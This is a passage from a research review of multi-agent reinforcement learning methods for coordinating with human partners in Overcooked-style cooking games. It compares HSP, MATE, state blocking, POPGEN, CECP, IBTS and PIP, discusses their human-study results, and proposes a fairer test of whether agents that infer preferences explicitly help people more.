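Earlier methods trained an agent with a pool of varied partners, but all of those partners were trying to score points. HSP gives some of them a hidden reward $R_w$ instead:

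$$R_w(s,a,b)=w^\top\phi(s,a,b),$$

where $\phi$ records events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights $w$ say how much the partner likes or dislikes each one. Training has four steps:

1. Draw many sets of weights at random.
2. For each set, train a partner that maximises the hidden reward alongside an agent that maximises the points.
3. Keep the partners that differ most in how often they cause each event.
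4. Train the final agent to score points with partners drawn from this pool.

In practice, half of the 36 partners in the pool come from an older method and play for points.

HSP's developers prove that some hidden reward can produce any human policy that doesn't adapt to its partner. For a soft response with β = 1, one such reward is the logarithm of the policy's probabilities. A cook who fetches tomatoes 80% of the time and onions 20% could have a reward of −0.22 for tomatoes and −1.61 for onions, whatever the reason for the habit. Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar freedom in choosing rewards to show that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. This ambiguity isn't a problem for HSP, because a training partner only has to behave as a person might.

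HSP's final agent uses the history of the game but doesn't estimate a reward during play. It can best use that history by acting as if it were updating a belief about which partner it has. Suppose that 6 of the 36 partners in the pool like tomatoes and pick one up first 90% of the time, while the other 30 do so 5% of the time. After seeing its partner pick up a tomato first, an ideal agent would put the probability that the partner likes tomatoes at 78%. If the pool contained no such partner, that probability would stay at zero however many tomatoes the person fetched.

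The earlier methods failed in a similar way in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. The players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. In fictitious co-play (FCP), which trains an agent with self-play partners and their earlier, less skilled versions, every partner learned to make only onion soup. The final agent then put onions into a person's tomato soup, and the mixture was worth nothing.

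Yu and colleagues compared HSP with FCP and two methods that encourage more varied partners. MEP rewards a pool of partners for varied actions, and TrajDiv rewards it for varied paths through the game. The human study had 60 volunteers, or 12 per kitchen on average. The table also includes a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes in the pot.

| Average score | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
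| Distant Tomato, with the scripted partner | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato, with people making onion soup | 343.7 | 325.1 | 334.7 | 340.3 |
| Many Orders, with people | 316.8 | 320.6 | 323.5 | 382.5 |

The scripted partner shows how badly an agent can fail when it has never encountered a partner with a different preference. The scripts differed from every partner in HSP's pool, but they were made of the same kinds of events that HSP varies, which probably helped HSP.

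The human results are less clear. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and they clearly preferred HSP. They then tried to score as many points as possible. In Distant Tomato the best strategy is to make onion soup, so the agents had little need to adapt to a taste for tomatoes, and HSP scored about the same as the others. HSP was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already held some, but it did so only 1.41 times per game on average, and a soup needs three.

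HSP had a large lead in Many Orders, 59 points over the next best method. It took 5.6 soups per game from the middle of the kitchen's three pots, which the other agents mostly ignored. This was better teamwork, but it may have had little to do with inferring what anyone wanted. Of the onion-only kitchens, HSP did significantly better with people in just one, Counter Circuit, where it was better at passing onions across the counter.

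### Recipes that only one player can see

In Distant Tomato, the person's taste is private, but both recipes always earn points. OvercookedV2 goes further by hiding the recipe from one player. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) used a kitchen in which one agent sees the order and the other has to infer it, mainly from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot. Each agent also sees only the part of the kitchen around it. This is much like an assistance game, because the players share a reward that depends on the order, which only one of them knows.

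Inferring the recipe is only useful if the agent is looking at the right moment. The agents' views overlapped for about 262 of the 400 steps, and then only in a small area. The researchers' method, MATE, therefore lets each agent see which part of the scene its partner's network is focusing on. In training, agents learn to attend to the objects their partner will look at next. This helps the other agent notice the ingredient that the informed agent brings to the pot and work out which soup to deliver.

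The table shows each agent's average score with its training partner and with a partner from a separate training run. MATE builds on other-play, which randomly relabels the ingredients during training so that agents can't rely on arbitrary conventions.

| Method | Own partner | Separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 167.6 | 104.2 |
| Other-play | not given | 116.8 |
| Self-play with more randomness | 208.6 | 125.3 |
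| MATE | 143.3 | 132.2 |

For self-play with more randomness, each score comes from the setting that did best on that measure. MATE scored 7 points higher than this method when paired with separately trained partners, but that lead could be due to chance because it is smaller than the method's standard error of 14.4. MATE lost 8% of its score when it changed partners, compared with 38% for ordinary self-play.

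A simpler game shows that partners can fail to coordinate even when both know the objective. Two agents see five cards and get a reward if they choose the same one. They can point to cards for seven rounds before making a final choice in private. Separately trained self-play agents did no better than chance (20%), because each pair had learned its own convention for which card or position to choose. MATE agents chose the same card 82% of the time. Inferring a partner's reward would not help in this game, since any matching choice earns the reward.

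All of MATE's partners were AI agents. A person has no attention map to share, so they would need to provide a similar signal, perhaps through an eye tracker. Benintendi and colleagues leave open whether such a signal would help people and machines work together.

### Training with varied partners and kitchens

Several recent methods vary an agent's training without trying to infer a reward. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, penalise training partners for entering certain states:

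$$\tilde R(s,a,b,s')=R(s,a,b,s')-\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[s'\in\tilde S].$$

$\tilde S$ is the set of blocked states and α is the penalty. For example, a partner that is penalised for walking past the first pot may learn to use the second. In practice, the penalty grows as the partner gets closer to a blocked state. The final agent trains with these partners for the ordinary reward, without information about which states are blocked. In effect, the penalty is a hidden reward like those in HSP, but nobody has to list the events that might affect a partner's reward.

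Blocking the wrong state can make a partner useless, for instance by keeping it away from the only plates. The method therefore estimates the value $\Delta V$ the team loses when a state is blocked, and picks states to block with probability proportional to $\exp(-\kappa\,\Delta V)$. It raises $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 during training. At $\kappa = 1$, it picks a state about a twentieth as often as one whose $\Delta V$ is 3 lower.

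In one test, four agents had to go to four different destinations, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained with state blocking scored 982 with copies of themselves and 957 with agents from separate training runs. FCP, the next best method with separately trained partners, scored 987 with copies and 236 with agents from separate runs. Kang and colleagues also report strong results with human partners.

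*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to create training partners. One model describes different ways to play, such as always taking onions to the pot, and turns each description into a program. The same model judges from the program's play whether it matches the description, and a second model suggests improvements. In *Overcooked*, an agent trained with these partners divided its work almost evenly between filling pots, starting them, scooping soup and serving it, depending on what its partner left undone. With its most difficult scripted test partner, the agent averaged 31.2 points, compared with 11.2 for the next best method, but its score varied greatly across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6.

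Varying the kitchen can also help. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many layouts. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that it does, even with human partners. Jha and colleagues' method, CEC, trains one self-play agent in a large number of generated kitchens.

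CEC agents still form conventions, though. In a simple task where two agents must meet at one of two goals, they did well in new places with familiar partners but worse with new partners. With both new at once, they earned about half as much as agents trained with the newer method, CECP. CECP first trains several partners in many generated kitchens, then trains the final agent with all of them in many kitchens. The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game. Its training objective is

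$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $z_t$ summarises the game so far, $a_t$ is the agent's own action and λ sets how much prediction matters. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so an agent that predicts it well must have learned something about the partner.

CECP's developers tested it with 73 people in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Each person played 200 steps with each of six agents. CECP scored significantly higher on average than the other five, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the others had trained specifically in them. By the developers' own measure, CECP's training partners were also less varied than those of CoMeDi, a method that looks for partners who work badly with each other, so the variety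 of its partners alone doesn't seem to explain CECP's lead.

An agent can also try to change how its partner works. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, do this with a method called IBTS. They first train a pool of teams, rewarding agents for actions that make a useful response from a teammate more likely. A separate network then estimates $p_t(m)$, how closely the current game resembles the play of each team $m$. If $S(m)$ is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current game is

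$$Q_t=\sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m),$$

and the final agent gets a bonus in training whenever $Q_t$ rises over the next few steps. Say there are two teams, one with a score of 0.9 and one with 0.3. If the game's resemblance to the better team rises from 40% to 70%, its quality rises from 0.54 to 0.72.

Thirty people tested IBTS, ten of them alone with a machine and twenty in pairs with a machine. IBTS scored significantly higher than both MEP and GAMMA, which draws its training partners from a generative model, in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In the Pipeline kitchen, teams of one person and a machine scored 251 with IBTS, 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. In Forced Coordination, teams of two people and a machine scored 479 with IBTS, 435 with MEP and 423 with GAMMA. Each comparison used only ten teams, and the correction for multiple tests applied only within each kitchen. The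 game also waited for every player to act before advancing, which removes much of the time pressure of working together.

IBTS steers a team towards whatever scores well, which is useful when everyone wants to make the most soup. If someone prefers tomato soup in Distant Tomato, IBTS might steer them towards onions because onion soup earns more points.

### Predicting the partner's next move

In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train an agent, PIP, to predict its partner's behaviour explicitly. PIP plays a cooking game in which it sees only a window of 7 × 7 squares around itself. It maintains one belief about what its partner will do in the next few steps and which actions the partner tends to take later on, and another about where the partner is now and will be soon, even when out of sight. During training,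 its predictions are checked against recordings of the partner, but in play it relies only on what it has seen itself.

PIP also uses a better way to generate training partners, so the researchers tested its parts separately with 12 simulated partners in one kitchen:

| Version of the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard generated partners, no predictions | 163.3 |
| Better generated partners, no predictions | 181.6 |
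| Standard partners, both predictions | 183.1 |
| Better partners, predicted actions | 211.0 |
| Better partners, predicted location | 213.2 |
| Better partners, both predictions | 249.0 |

The better partners alone added 18 points to the standard version's score, and the predictions alone added 20. Together they added 86, so each helped much more when combined with the other. When the researchers removed the predictions from the finished agent's decisions, its score fell most with the partners who were out of sight most often. This is good evidence that the agent benefits from the predictions themselves and not only from a larger or better-trained network.

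Sixty-six people then played with PIP and two other agents, GAMMA and GOAT, both of which generate their training partners. They scored highest with PIP, ranked it first most often, and rated it best in all six survey categories. The study tested only the complete version of PIP, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from PIP's predictions.

"Intention" in this study means where the partner will go and what they will do, not why. If someone walks to the tomatoes, PIP may correctly predict that they will pick one up, but it doesn't infer whether they want tomato soup or have run out of onions. The prediction is enough for staying out of their way, though it helps less with deciding which ingredient to fetch if someone refills the onions.

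The evidence for CECP's predictions has a similar limit. Its agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and removing the prediction objective clearly reduced its scores with separately trained agents. Its predictions were also more accurate in higher-scoring games, but this doesn't prove that they caused the higher scores, since skilled players may be easier to predict.

Zhang and colleagues found that the agent had mainly learned to track how skilled its partners were. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, because it predicted that the partner would add another. With a less skilled partner, it put the onion in a different pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would get made. This adaptation is useful, but it doesn't require knowing what the partner wants. The developers say that the agent's internal summary captures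 broad skill rather than detailed, partner-specific intent.

### The missing comparison

The table lists what each agent in five of the human studies estimated about its partner during play.

| Study | People | Compared with | Estimate of the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | self-play, population-based training | none |
| Yu and colleagues (HSP) | 60 | FCP, MEP, TrajDiv | none stated explicitly |
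| Zhang and colleagues (CECP) | 73 | FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, CEC | its effect on the next state |
| Sheng and Paleja (IBTS) | 30 | MEP, GAMMA | which training team the game resembles |
| Yang and colleagues (PIP) | 66 | GAMMA, GOAT | next actions and location |

None of these agents estimates a reward during play, so the studies don't show whether doing so would help people more than the alternatives. The studies described earlier of AssistanceZero and of robots that learn which jobs a person prefers did test explicit inference with people, but neither included an agent trained with a varied pool of partners. The study of Bayesian Delegation involved people only as observers.

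In these studies, no language model infers another player's preferences from play and then uses them to cooperate. *POPGEN* uses language models to write training partners. Sheng and Paleja use GPT-5-mini to play partners with different personalities, such as an agreeable or a cautious one.

Comparing scores across studies wouldn't settle the question either, because the details of training can matter more than the method. HSP's developers retrained FCP under their own conditions and tested it with the human models from Carroll and colleagues. In one role in Asymmetric Advantages, FCP scored 283, while the best previously published score was 141. HSP scored 300. Other-play's score in the hidden-recipe kitchen rose from its original 47 to 117 after Benintendi and colleagues changed how the agents saw the kitchen.

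A fair test would compare an agent that keeps an explicit probability for each dish with one that has trained with partners who wanted different dishes. Both would have to train for equally long, with the same recipes and the same view of the kitchen. Each participant would get a private order or choose a dish, and some of these dishes would take longer to make than others. The score would count only the dishes that the person wanted, so that an agent couldn't do well by making onion soup for everyone.
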